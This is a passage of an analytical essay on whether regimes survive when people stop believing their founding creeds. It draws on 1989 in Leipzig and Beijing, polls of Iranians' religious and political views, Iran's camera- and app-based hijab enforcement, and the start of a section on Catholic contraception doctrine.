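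In Romania, Nicolae Ceaușescu was still willing to use force, but this did not save him once the army stopped obeying. His forces fired on protesters in Timișoara on 17 December 1989 and in Bucharest a few days later. On 22 December the army changed sides, and on 25 December a firing squad executed him and his wife. *Uncivil Society* notes that many people regard Romania as the great exception, a coup or a stolen revolution.

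A change of generation, which reached the regime through succession, partly explains the rulers' loss of belief. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the party replaced the last of them with Gorbachev, who was 54. He had been 24 when Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, an experience that shaped many of the reformers of the 1980s.

Soviet citizens born after 1945 had moved furthest from the official creed, but they had almost no place in the senior leadership in 1985. Gorbachev's generation still largely supported state ownership, if emigrants' views are a guide, and he meant to repair socialism. His generation brought to the leadership a mistaken belief that the system could survive honest criticism.

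Year of birth was also a poor guide to what an individual leader would do. Alexander Yakovlev, who did more than almost anyone to loosen Soviet censorship, was born in 1923. Three of the eight men who led the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 were born in 1937, six years after him. In the summer of 1989, Egon Krenz, also born in 1937, publicly defended the Chinese government's use of force in Beijing.

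### Beijing, 3–4 June 1989

The protests in Beijing began after 15 April 1989, when Hu Yaobang died. He was a reformer whom the party had forced out as leader two years earlier. Students gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn him and stayed to demand dialogue, a freer press and action against corruption. By the middle of May, about a million people were on the streets, including workers, journalists and some officials. Kuran's cascade had therefore happened in Beijing before it happened in Leipzig that October, and on a larger scale.

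The leadership was divided. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, wanted to conciliate the students. Deng Xiaoping, who was 84 and chaired the commission that controlled the army, sided with those who wanted force, as did other veterans of the revolution. The government declared martial law on 20 May, but crowds surrounded the first convoys and the troops withdrew to the outskirts.

One commander, Xu Qinxian of the 38th Group Army, refused an order to bring his troops into the city. The leadership arrested him and put other officers in charge of his army, which was among the units that fought their way to the centre on the night of 3 June. Soldiers shot bystanders as well as people blocking the roads. The government put the dead at between 200 and 300, including soldiers. Other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. The party dismissed Zhao and kept him under house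 arrest until he died in 2005.

Many of the soldiers sent into Beijing were about the same age as the students, which suggests that new recruits do not necessarily bring new values into the ranks. Most of these soldiers came from the countryside, where the reforms of the 1980s had raised incomes and few people had joined the protests. The leaders also summoned units from several parts of the country, so one general's refusal did not stop the operation. Such refusals matter most when other officers expect them to spread.

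### What two cities can and cannot show

In both Beijing and Leipzig, protests grew well past the point where fear should have kept people at home. The Chinese leadership then ordered troops to fire and found some who would, while in Leipzig nobody gave the order. Widespread disbelief and large crowds were therefore not enough to bring down a regime whose rulers were willing to use force and whose army obeyed. Security forces in many other countries have also had to choose whether to fire on protesters, and those cases are better evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

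Two cases, China and East Germany, cannot show that the rulers' belief in themselves made the difference. China's party had won a civil war with its own army, whereas East Germany's had come to power under Soviet occupation and relied on Soviet troops. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans on television every evening, and some had just left for the West through Hungary. China's economy had been growing quickly for a decade, though inflation had angered people in the cities. Any of these differences might matter more than what Deng or Honecker believed. Their beliefs may not have differed much, since both men belonged to the founding generations of their states and Honecker's government had praised the Chinese leaders' decision in June.

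The outcomes in Beijing and Leipzig were not independent either. Four months after the killings in Beijing, people in Leipzig knew that protesters could be shot. Masur's warning, the leaflets and the chants of "No violence!" were partly a response to those killings, and the officials who held back may have had them in mind too. If the Chinese government had backed down in June, Leipzig's police might have been less careful in October.

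Force kept the Chinese Communist Party in power, but its leaders went on revising its founding goals. They had broken up the collective farms before 1989, and in the early 1990s they adopted what they called a socialist market economy. A decade later, they opened the party to businesspeople.

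## How far have Iranians born after the revolution moved from its creed?

Iran's rulers have changed their founding goals much less than China's rulers have. In March 1979, two months after the Shah left the country, Iranians voted on a single question, whether Iran should become an Islamic Republic, and officially 98% said yes. The constitution of that December required all laws to conform to Islam and gave supreme authority to a senior Islamic jurist. Khomeini, who had worked out the theory behind this office in exile, was the first to hold it. He called for women to wear headscarves in government offices in 1979, and in 1983 parliament made it a crime for women to appear in public without one.

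In 1989 the regime revised the constitution and added a clause declaring the state's Islamic character, the jurist's leadership and the official religion unalterable. The same revision relaxed the conditions for becoming the leading jurist. Previously he had to be a source of emulation, one of the few top clerics whose rulings ordinary Shia Muslims choose to follow, and Ali Khamenei, Khomeini's successor, was not. The regime compromised on its creed when it needed a new ruler, but it has never reconsidered whether a jurist should rule.

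Iran's population has turned over quickly. In the early 1980s women had more than six children each on average, so the first cohorts born under the Islamic Republic were very large. By the early 2000s the average was about two. Literacy among Iranians aged six and over rose from less than half in 1976 to almost nine in ten by 2016. Women also became a majority of new university students. The age structure in Maleki's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (2026) implies that about 70% of literate people aged 15 and over were born after the revolution. Everyone under about 65 has come of age since it.

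### What anonymous online polls find

Pollsters in Iran can't simply ask people at their doors whether they want to keep the Islamic Republic, so the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a foundation registered in the Netherlands, surveys Iranians anonymously online. In June 2020 it spread a questionnaire through social media, including channels that supported the regime, and analysed the answers of almost 40,000 people living in Iran.

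In *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion*, Maleki and Tamimi Arab (2020) reported that 32% of respondents called themselves Shia Muslims, 5% Sunni Muslims and 3% Sufi mystics. These figures are the source of the claim that only 40% of Iranians are Muslim, whereas the country's census puts the share at 99.5%. While 78% of respondents believed in God, only 37% believed in life after death, and 72% opposed the compulsory headscarf. More than nine in ten had grown up in families that believed in God, and 47% said they had gone from religious to non-religious.

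GAMAAN also asks how people would vote in a free referendum on whether to have an Islamic Republic, the question put to voters in 1979. Maleki (2025) reports in *Iranians’ Political Preferences in 2024* that 71% would have voted against it in March 2019, 81% during the protests of December 2022 and 68% in June 2024. Between 15% and 20% would have voted for it each time.

GAMAAN ran its latest poll from 20 to 27 June 2026, after security forces killed large numbers of protesters in January and after the United States and Israel killed Khamenei in a war. Of the respondents, 13% preferred an Islamic Republic to other political systems. About 47% thought the regime had to change before anything else could, and 9% supported the principles of the revolution and the Supreme Leader, down from 17% in September 2021.

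By then GAMAAN had switched to recruiting respondents through virtual private networks (VPNs), which Iranians use to get round internet censorship. About 97% of respondents received the link through a VPN called Psiphon. The poll represents literate residents aged 15 and over, who make up about nine-tenths of that age group. The 31,450 respondents looked very different from that population.

| | Respondents, June 2026 | Literate population aged 15 and over |
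|---|---|---|
| Women | 23% | 48% |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 8% | 28% |
| University graduates | 68% | 26% |
| Living in villages | 5% | 20% |

GAMAAN corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. On average, a respondent under 30 counts about six times as much as one aged 50 or over. Weighting makes the results less precise, so Maleki gives an effective sample size of 6,211, meaning that the results are as precise as those from 6,211 randomly chosen people. The loss was greater in 2020, when almost 40,000 respondents gave an effective sample of 1,911.

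### The case against the online polls

Weighting can correct for age, sex, schooling and place of residence, but not for whatever makes one person answer the questionnaire while a similar neighbour ignores it. Maleki and Tamimi Arab acknowledged that people with a special interest in the topic are more likely to take part, and that an online survey tends to reach people who think like its organisers. In 2020 they also weighted by how people had voted in the 2017 presidential election, which partly controls for political bias. The 2026 weights use no political variable, although a sample of people who had installed a tool to evade state censorship could well need one.

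VPN use is widespread in Iran, however. About 85% of Iranians use the internet, and an Iranian university study found that 84% of them rely on VPNs. But only three to five million people used Psiphon each day at the time of the poll.

The answers about religious identity are also unstable. According to *Religion in Iran*, an encyclopaedia article comparing the surveys, the share of GAMAAN's respondents who identified as Shia was 32% in 2020, 56% in February 2022 and 37.5% that December. Real conversions can't explain swings of that size in two and a half years, so the result must depend heavily on how the question is worded or who answers it. In *The secular-religious divide in Iran*, a chapter on three of the surveys, Maleki and Tamimi Arab (2024) put about half of the respondents under labels such as atheist, agnostic, spiritual, "none" or believing in God without religion, so that half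 includes people who still believe in God.

Some respondents seem to have chosen a religious label as a political statement. In 2020 nearly 8% chose Zoroastrianism, Iran's main religion before Islam, which would mean about 3.6 million literate adults. The 2011 census counted about 25,000 Zoroastrians. The researchers who ran the survey wrote in The Conversation that the answer was a sign of Persian nationalism and a wish for an alternative to Islam. That is plausible, and some of those who chose "atheist" or "none" may also have been expressing anger at the government.

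The best evidence in GAMAAN's favour is its turnout forecast for the presidential election of June 2024. A week before the vote, it forecast a turnout of between 22% and 35%, while two organisations that interviewed people by telephone or in person both forecast 51%. The official turnout was 40%, five points above GAMAAN's upper figure and 11 points below the others' forecast. Maleki warns that the authorities may have inflated the official figure, in which case the other polls did even worse. But this was a single test, and a poll that estimates turnout well can still overcount atheists.

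### What people tell an interviewer

The World Values Survey interviewed Iranians face to face in the spring of 2020, weeks before GAMAAN's religion survey, and 96.6% called themselves Muslim. In 2026 GAMAAN repeated some of the World Values Survey's questions. In both surveys 78% said work was very important in their lives, but 69% of the World Values Survey's respondents said religion was very important, compared with 22% of GAMAAN's.

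Maleki argues that the comparison supports his sample, because the two surveys agree on harmless topics such as work and differ on a sensitive one. But a sample with too many secular people would produce the same pattern, because secular and pious Iranians probably value work about equally. The six years between the surveys may also explain part of the difference on the sensitive topic.

The University of Maryland has polled Iranians since 2014. Its latest report, *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay 2025), draws on a random sample of 1,000 people reached by landline in September and October 2025, three months after that war with Israel and the United States. About 52% agreed that they trusted the authorities of the Islamic Republic. Only 38% wanted policymakers to take religious teachings into account "a lot", the lowest share since the series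 began, though another 37% wanted them to do so somewhat.

Views on the headscarf had moved further. About 65% said nobody should confront women who went without one, up from 55% in March 2024. Most of them still thought women should wear one.

The most telling figures come from a 2023 survey of values, for which Iran's Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance had 15,878 adults interviewed in person. The ministry kept the results secret, but BBC Persian published a leaked chapter in February 2024, and Alfoneh's *Iran*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, sets out the chapter's findings. Almost 73% agreed that religion must be separate from the state, compared with 31% in the ministry's 2015 survey. Iran International's *Government Study Shows Iranians Less Religious Than Before* gives the share who favoured a religious government as 22.5%. Iran International is an opposition broadcaster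 based in London, but it was reporting the ministry's numbers.

About 85% of respondents in the leaked survey said that Iranians had become less religious over the previous five years. This often-quoted figure reflects their impression of other people rather than their own faith. Only 10% called themselves non-religious, and 43% said they were very or extremely religious.

### Two errors in opposite directions

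Fear distorts polls that use interviewers, because people who answer the door or the telephone can't be sure who is listening. Some critics of the government give the loyal answer because it is safe, and others refuse to take part. Self-selection distorts online polls in the other direction. Iranians who dislike the government have more reason to use a VPN and fill in a questionnaire from the Netherlands, while its supporters may distrust both.

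Gallagher and colleagues tried to measure the effect of fear with a list experiment, the technique that hid Russians' individual views on the war in Ukraine. With this method, estimated trust in the authorities fell from 52% to between 44% and 47%, about half the drop found in Russia. However, a list experiment can't correct for people who hang up instead of taking part.

The researchers asked whether Iranians in general were afraid to voice political opinions. Only 22% said yes, and 6% of that group trusted the authorities. Gallagher and colleagues doubted that fear was widespread. But a frightened person may not tell a stranger on the telephone that people are afraid, so the answers can't settle how common fear was.

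Comparing similar questions shows where the two kinds of poll disagree.

| | GAMAAN, online | Interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 40% (2020) | 97% (World Values Survey, 2020) |
| Religion is very important | 22% (2026) | 69% (World Values Survey, 2020) |
| Never perform the daily prayers | 60% (2020) | 22% (ministry, 2023) |
| Women must wear the headscarf | 15% (2020) | 41% (ministry, 2023) |
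| Keep religion out of legislation, or separate from the state | 68% (2020) | 73% (ministry, 2023) |

Although the polls differ in wording and year, they nearly agree on support for separating religion from the state, while disagreeing widely about faith. Fear should have lowered the ministry's 73%, since respondents had to tell the government's own interviewers that they rejected its basis. However many Iranians are believers, a large majority seem to want religion and government separate.

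Each kind of poll is most trustworthy on the answers its method makes less likely. GAMAAN finds 13% to 20% support for the Islamic Republic, which is probably a minimum. Maryland's list experiment found 44% to 47%, which may be close to a maximum because it was done shortly after a foreign attack and before the killings of January 2026. The range is wide, and people can trust the authorities without preferring the system.

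### Do the young lead?

Maleki's breakdown of the June 2024 poll does not show the pattern expected from generational replacement, in which the cohorts that made the revolution would still support it and those born since would not.

| June 2024 | Aged 20–29 | Aged 30–49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote against the Islamic Republic | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Would vote for it | 20% | 20% | 16% |
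| Oppose government by religious law | 71% | 64% | 67% |
| Want regime change before any other change | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| Support the revolution's principles and the Supreme Leader | 10% | 11% | 12% |

Young Iranians are no more likely than their elders to reject the regime, but they want more urgently to get rid of it. The middle group, who went to school between the early 1980s and about 2012, opposes it least. Maleki suggests that people over 50 can compare it with the life they remember before 1979. Among the Harvard Project's refugees, those who remembered Russia before its revolution were likewise more hostile to the Soviet system than those who had grown up in it.

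Iranians' views on government by religious law differ more by education and place of residence than by age. About 73% of graduates opposed it, compared with 57% of people without a degree, and 68% of city residents opposed it, compared with 50% of villagers. As in the Soviet Union, the people with the most schooling are the least attached to the regime's creed.

Young Iranians have moved further from the revolution's creed than their elders in religion and private conduct. GAMAAN's online results table, *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020), shows that 52% of people in their twenties had gone from religious to non-religious, compared with 46% of those aged 30 to 49 and 41% of those aged 50 and over. The share was highest among the young even though they had had the least time to change. About 41% of people in their twenties drank alcohol, which the law forbids, compared with a quarter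 of those aged 50 and over.

These figures probably understate the gap between generations. GAMAAN covers only literate people, and Iranians who can't read are mostly old and probably more devout. A 70-year-old Iranian who uses a VPN is also less typical of their age group than a 25-year-old who does. On the other hand, only 2,542 of the respondents in June 2026 were under 30, so the results for young people rest on a small group that may be unusual in ways nobody can check.

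The speed of change is better evidence that people of all ages have changed their views. In the ministry's surveys, support for separating religion from the state rose by 42 percentage points between 2015 and 2023. In the replacement model used earlier for Western Europe, about 13% of adults are replaced in eight years. Even if every adult who died had opposed separation and every new adult favoured it, replacement would have raised support by only about 13 points. The other 29 points or so must have come from people who were already adults in 2015 and changed their minds.

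Religious practice changed almost as fast. According to Iran International's *Holy irony* (2025), the political scientist Ali Sarihan found that the share of Iranians who always or often prayed fell from 78% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. The replacement of older generations by younger ones could account for at most a little over half of that drop.

This looks like a strong period effect, but some of it may be a change in candour. In 2015 Iran had just reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers, and many people hoped for better times. By 2023 American sanctions had returned and security forces had crushed several waves of protest. People who had hidden their views from the ministry's interviewers in 2015 may have stopped doing so. Neither a regime nor a pollster can easily tell a real change in views from greater candour.

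Political attitudes can also move back. In GAMAAN's polls, the share who put regime change first rose from 42% in February 2022 to 60% during the protests that December, fell to 36% by June 2024 and has since risen to 47%. Among women, the share who would vote for the Islamic Republic nearly doubled between December 2022 and June 2024, from about 13% to 24%, although Maleki cautions that differences between the samples may explain some of that. These shifts happened and reversed too quickly to come from one generation replacing another.

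### Losing faith and rejecting clerical rule

An Iranian may pray five times a day and still think that clerics should not govern. In the ministry's survey, about 77% agreed that God judges people's deeds on the day of judgement, and a similar share professed strong devotion to the Prophet's family, which is central to Shia Islam. Yet 47% followed no source of emulation, and about 62% agreed that devotion depends on a pure heart and not on saying prayers. Alfoneh concludes that Iranians have developed a personal religion without the clergy.

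A Shia believer can reject the Supreme Leader's authority and still be quite orthodox. When Khomeini set out his theory of clerical government in 1970, most senior Shia scholars did not share it, and many still don't.

Opinions about the headscarf show the same distinction. In the ministry's survey, 46% disapproved of women going without one but said they did not interfere. Two years later, 44% of Maryland's respondents said that women should wear it but that nobody should confront those who don't. These people share the regime's view of proper dress but reject its claim to enforce it. Their view of enforcement matters more for the legitimacy gap because it concerns the right to rule.

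Faith has probably weakened as well. In a 1975 national survey, under a Shah who wanted a more secular country, over 80% of Iranians said they always prayed and fasted. In 2023, 45.5% told the ministry that they always prayed and 42% that they always fasted.

The sociologist Abdolmohammad Kazemipur argues in *Sacred as Secular* (2022) that theocracy itself secularises. When clerics run the state, people blame religion for inflation, corruption and police violence. Prayer becomes a way to get a government job, so it is weaker evidence of belief. The rulers also have to put the needs of the state above religious law. In January 1988 Khomeini wrote that government took precedence even over prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. In 2003 Kazemipur and Ali Rezaei compared national surveys from 1975 and 2001 and found that religion had become more personal and less organised, and that practice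 had declined more than belief.

The sociologist Asef Bayat calls the outcome post-Islamism, a stage at which political Islam has lost its appeal although many people keep a private faith. Iran International goes further, claiming that the more the state enforced religion, the more clearly Iranians separated faith from government. Enforcement and secularisation did happen together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

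Iranians might have become less religious under any government. They moved to cities, learned to read and went online, and religion declined alongside such changes in Western Europe, which had no theocracy. Alfoneh notes that the share of people calling themselves "not religious" in ten Arab countries rose from 8% in 2013 to 13% in 2018–19. Urbanization, schooling and internet access fit the larger differences by schooling and residence in GAMAAN's data, but they fit less well with a 42-point shift in eight years, because most adults had finished school long before.

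Comparison with other Muslim countries gives Kazemipur some support. Gallagher and colleagues compare their findings with Pew Research Center surveys that asked how much influence the Quran should have on a country's laws. The share answering "a great deal" was 82% in Bangladesh, 62% in Malaysia and 59% in Indonesia. In Iran, 38% wanted religious teachings to count "a lot". The questions are not identical, and the countries differ in many other ways.

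Growing prosperity, which drives value change in Inglehart's theory, does not explain Iran well. When Maryland's pollsters asked people to name one thing they would change about the country, 48% wanted it to be more prosperous, 28% safer, 17% more orderly and only 5% more democratic and free. Some may have avoided the last answer out of caution. But people who put prices and safety first would count as materialists in Inglehart's surveys, and they have still turned against clerical government.

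They have not agreed on a replacement either. In June 2026, 34% of GAMAAN's respondents preferred a monarchy and 28% a secular republic, while a quarter had no clear preference. Two years earlier, 89% had approved of democracy, but 43% also approved of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections. The young differed most from their elders on this question, with about 34% of people in their twenties approving of such a leader, compared with 45% of everyone older.

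## Has automated enforcement held Iran's dress code in place?

By autumn 2025, most Iranians polled said that nobody should confront a woman who went without a headscarf. The law still required women to wear one, and the government had spent more than two years trying to enforce it with cameras, text messages and a phone app. Probably no other government has come closer to testing whether automated enforcement can preserve a founding rule after people's values have changed.

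Iran turned to automated enforcement after the morality police, who patrolled the streets to enforce the dress code, had set off a revolt. They detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly, and she died in custody on 16 September 2022. Protests spread under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and security forces killed more than 500 people, according to *Iran hesitant to enforce mandatory headscarf law*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel from September 2026.

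Much of the evidence on what came next is from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up that November. Iran never let the investigators in, and its Foreign Ministry, in a *Clarification Note*, called their 2025 reports an "engineered arrangement of claims". But the mission took many of its facts from announcements by Iran's own police, judges and state media.

### From the camera to the car park

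Police were already using automated enforcement against uncovered women in 2019, when drivers shared text messages they had received about improper headscarves in their cars. Kazemi and Mohajerin (2023), writing on Filter.Watch, a site about internet control in Iran, report that some men with long hair said they had received the same warnings. Kazemi and Mohajerin concluded that the authorities claimed to use face recognition but still relied on simpler methods.

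In April 2023 the national police chief, Ahmad Reza Radan, announced a "smart" programme of surveillance cameras. Women caught a second time would go to court, police would confiscate cars carrying uncovered women, and the authorities would close businesses that ignored breaches of the dress code. MyJoyOnline reported that women across the country responded by posting pictures of themselves unveiled in public.

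The best-documented tool is Nazer, a phone app for reporting women without headscarves in vehicles. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) on Iran describes the app from a copy the investigators obtained. Only police officers and people the state has vetted can use it. A user enters the car's number plate and the place and time of the sighting. Software flags the car for the police and immediately texts the registered owner, warning that police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

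The app therefore relies on a person to notice and classify each breach. An automated system then finds the car's owner and sends the warning, and officers seize the car. The owner may not be the woman who was reported, and Amnesty International (2024) reviewed warnings that police had sent to women's male relatives.

Cameras can detect some violations of the dress code. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes wider camera coverage from April 2023 and the reported use of AI to pick out uncovered women in streets and cars. One woman said that a camera near an airport had recorded her number plate and alerted the police, who stopped her and took her car. In May 2024 the authorities used a camera drone to look for uncovered women at the Tehran book fair.

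The evidence for face recognition is thinner. Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran reportedly had new recognition software at its gate from April 2024, but it was security staff who reportedly turned away about 200 women for not wearing the chador, a full-length cloak, as well as men in T-shirts.

The police also sent more officers onto the streets nationwide from 13 April 2024, under a plan called Noor. In Tehran the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, added trained monitors they called "ambassadors of kindness".

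| Step | What machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an uncovered woman | Cameras and drones filmed streets, cars and events, and AI reportedly picked women out | Patrols and vetted app users kept watch |
| Identify her | Software matched number plates to owners and reportedly recognised some faces | Police stopped women and monitored social media |
| Judge the case | Nothing documented beyond the reported use of AI | App users chose the type of breach, and judges ruled on police photographs |
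| Decide the penalty | Software sent a standard warning | Judges and prosecutors chose fines, classes, prison or flogging |
| Carry it out | Nothing documented | Police impounded cars, and officials sealed businesses |

People carried out the punishments, and did so unevenly. Most of the women whose court records the mission reviewed were fined. But in November 2024 the authorities lashed Roshnak Alishah 14 times after she posted a video of herself, with her hair uncovered, confronting a man who had assaulted her. In July 2024 a police officer shot at a moving car and paralysed a passenger, Arezou Badri. The police had already registered the car for dress-code breaches, but they denied that the shooting was related to the headscarf and said the driver had ignored an order to stop.

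The number of women the system reached is uncertain. A human rights organisation that the mission considered credible estimated that the authorities acted against 30,629 women in 2024 and arrested 644 of them. That is about one in a thousand of Iran's more than 30 million women aged 15 and over. The count must leave out many warnings, because officials reported more than 97,500 over the New Year holiday of 2025 alone.

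The police also released some of the cars they had seized. In June 2024 they announced the release of 8,000 cars impounded over headscarves, and in October the head of Tehran's police said that "many inquiries" from the public had led them to release cars seized through Nazer. Owners had been queuing for hours at police stations, sometimes with hundreds of others. Seizures continued until at least late January 2025, but the mass returns suggest that the police could seize cars faster than they could handle the complaints.

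### The stricter law that never took effect

Parliament wanted much heavier penalties. Its "hijab and chastity" law, published in final form at the end of November 2024, allowed fines equivalent to up to $12,000, more than a typical Iranian earns in a year. Women could also face up to ten years in prison, travel bans, or the loss of a job or university place. The law would have increased surveillance and made businesses enforce the rules or risk closure.

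The dress-code law was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. A day later, the Supreme National Security Council announced that it had suspended the law for review. In January, the government's spokeswoman said some of its provisions "could have had social consequences".

Masoud Pezeshkian, elected president that summer, had promised to ease enforcement. But the constitution requires the Supreme Leader to approve the council's decisions, so Ali Khamenei presumably accepted the delay. Eight months earlier, Khamenei had said the government and the courts had a legal duty to enforce the headscarf.

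*Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) found that the president had still not signed the law in March 2026. The 1983 headscarf law remains in force.

### Crop tops and sealed cafes

In October 2025 a Tehran official announced a force of 80,000 volunteers to monitor women's dress. Between June and October that year, the authorities closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other venues for serving women without headscarves. These measures did not restore earlier levels of compliance. Kaviani, in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, reported in June 2026 that the patrols had largely vanished and that uncovered hair had become common, though the change was uneven.

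By September, women in Tehran were sitting at outdoor cafes in crop tops, the Associated Press reported. Three women said security forces at checkpoints had not commented on their uncovered hair. Those forces often included the Basij, the volunteer militia that enforces morality rules. A fourth woman had gone bareheaded to a government office, where officials are normally strict.

Older shopkeepers have adapted cautiously. Pariya Senyari, 47, sells short skirts in central Tehran but keeps long coats in her window to avoid trouble. "We can't force this new generation to wear headscarves anymore," she says in *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom*, an AFP report published by The Times of Israel in November 2026. These accounts come mostly from Tehran, and nobody has published a count of how many women go uncovered in Tehran or elsewhere.

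Officials have been unusually open about why they hold back on enforcement. "We can't enter into that front as we ought to because of wartime conditions," said Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician whose son-in-law, Mojtaba Khamenei, succeeded his father as Supreme Leader in 2026. Hossein Taeb, the new head of the Basij, told commanders to deal with the headscarf without harming "internal cohesion". Pouran Nazemi, an activist and former political prisoner in Tehran, said more bluntly that the authorities were afraid of protests.

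Hard-liners draw the opposite conclusion from the same war. The newspaper Kayhan, whose editor is the Supreme Leader's representative at the paper, called confronting unveiled women a decisive part of the war, arguing that the enemy had lost on the battlefield and was now attacking Iran's culture. In late September the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, ordered prosecutors to act firmly against "social anomalies". Tehran's prosecutors then opened a case against the organisers of an art fair where women had appeared unveiled.

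On 10 November the judiciary's news agency announced arrests on Iranshahr Street in Tehran, which is known for its cafes. ABC Color's *Las autoridades iraníes detienen a varias mujeres por no usar el velo* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that those arrested had links to groups that openly promote breaking the headscarf rules. Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026) adds that security operations and business closures preceded the arrests. According to UA.News' *Seven cafes sealed in Iran over alleged violations of Islamic norms*, officials sealed four cafes in Fuman, in the north, and three in the eastern city of Birjand, where they acted on complaints from citizens.

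Some of the pressure to comply has shifted from patrols to service providers and members of the public. In a DW report carried by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, women said clinics and banks had refused to serve them without a headscarf. Supporters of the rule have urged people to boycott businesses run by uncovered women. Said Paivandi, a sociologist in France, told DW that direct enforcement had reached its limits and that supporters of the dress code were looking for other ways to secure compliance.

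Whether officials will cooperate is less clear. Asharq Al-Awsat's *إيرانيات يتحدين القيود ويخترن ملابسهن بحرية* ("Iranian women defy restrictions and choose their clothes freely") reports that in late October Tehran's prosecutor warned government managers against negligence. He said that 28 agencies had legal duties over the dress code and asked inspectors to review their performance within a month. The warning suggests that the agencies had not been enforcing the rule enthusiastically. Officials who let women pass may be following a policy from above or may no longer care, but outsiders can't tell which, and the officials' superiors may not know either.

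### What the regime would kill for

The state was cautious about headscarves even though it was willing to use violence. On 28 December 2025 protests broke out over a currency crash and rising living costs. They spread to all 31 provinces, and people began to call for the end of the Islamic Republic. On the evening of 8 January the government shut down the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to end the protests "without any restraint".

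Witnesses told the UN mission that they saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. The government later put the death toll at 3,117, including members of the security forces. A human rights organisation estimated more than 7,000 deaths, up to 6,500 of them protesters. The mission, which called its findings preliminary, said Iran had not seen violence on this scale since the 1979 revolution.

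Enough of Iran's security forces fired on protesters to empty the streets, whereas the police in Leipzig in 1989 held their fire. An internet shutdown, a cruder technology than face recognition, helped Iran's forces. It stopped people from seeing how many others were protesting, and Kuran's cascades depend on people seeing that. It also hid the killings as they got worse.

Seven weeks later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Ali Khamenei. By mid-March the airstrikes had killed around 1,300 people in Iran, according to UN agencies' figures cited in *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). Mojtaba Khamenei took over, but by September he had not appeared in public or released a recording. The war and an American naval blockade were pushing the economy towards collapse. In November the Islamic Republic was still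 in power.

The retreat on headscarves began under the father, so the change of leader did not cause it. His death did remove a longtime advocate of firm enforcement, and the son's position is unclear. Many of the calls for a crackdown come from figures linked to the son's office, but in August he put the war ahead of other issues.

The regime let one of its founding rules lapse in practice within a year of killing thousands of people to stay in power. Its creed allows this, since Khomeini put the needs of the state above religious law, and the constitution's unalterable clause does not mention dress. By leaving the law unchanged but unenforced, the rulers also avoided admitting that they had revised anything.

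### Did the cameras fail?

There is a good case that automated enforcement has not held the dress code in place. Cameras and text warnings had been in use for years by the time uncovered hair became commonplace. Even in 2024, with police out in force, the UN fact-finding mission heard that many women and girls in Tehran and two other provinces no longer covered their hair. The best-documented tools trace car owners through number plates, and there is little evidence that police could identify pedestrians by their faces on a large scale. The authorities have also kept recruiting people to enforce the code, from 80,000 volunteers to cafe owners who fear closure, and would not need so many if automated enforcement were effective.

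The alternative explanation is that the system worked well enough and the rulers chose not to use it fully. Women who had received a warning generally expected police to stop them anywhere and take their cars. The police seized thousands of cars but then gave them back, and the security council suspended the law that would have backed the warnings with very heavy fines. The state could also punish people remotely when it wanted to. In June 2025 the authorities disabled the SIM cards of journalists and activists, apparently over what they had posted, and some had to delete posts or publish praise of the government to get their service back. In March 2023 a member of parliament had announced a plan to do the same to uncovered women.

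Officials have an interest in presenting the retreat as a choice, because prudence in wartime is less embarrassing than losing control of the streets. But the security council suspended the stricter law six months before the first of the two recent wars, and even then the government said it feared the public's reaction. This is better evidence of restraint than anything officials said in 2026.

Both explanations are partly right, but restraint probably mattered more. Automated enforcement made uncovered women easier to find, but it did not make punishing them safer for the government, which was what worried the leadership. One death in custody had set off the protests of 2022, so a system that caught every uncovered woman would have given far more people a grievance at once. Even with better face recognition, the leaders would still have had to decide whether to punish these women, and there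 were far more of them than in 2022.

The cameras may still have slowed the change. In more traditional communities, the increased police presence of 2024 frightened some people into staying at home, and uncovered hair might have spread sooner if nobody had been watching. We can't measure this without a count of covered and uncovered women before and after the cameras arrived.

The restraint may not last either, because Haddad Adel's explanation implies that enforcement could return with peace. Sedigheh Vasmaghi, an Islamic scholar who stopped wearing the headscarf in 2023 and went to prison in 2024, fears a new crackdown after the war but points out that the earlier ones failed.

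## What happens when a religious community keeps its doctrine and its members change their minds?

Unlike the Islamic Republic, a church with a fixed doctrine usually has no police to enforce it. In most countries people aren't imprisoned for skipping a service, though families and neighbours can make life hard for doubters. Some members who disagree with a doctrine ignore it and stay, and others leave. Occasionally the leaders change the doctrine, and in a few communities the faithful have enough children to make up for the members who leave.

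### Catholics and contraception

In July 1968 Pope Paul VI issued *Humanae Vitae*, a letter to the whole Catholic Church that forbade all artificial birth control. Most members of the commission advising him had wanted to relax the ban. A minority answered that popes had condemned contraception for decades, and that Catholics would have little reason to trust the Church on other matters if it had been wrong about this one. Any institution that claims to teach permanent truths faces the same problem, because admitting one mistake makes its other teachings harder to trust.

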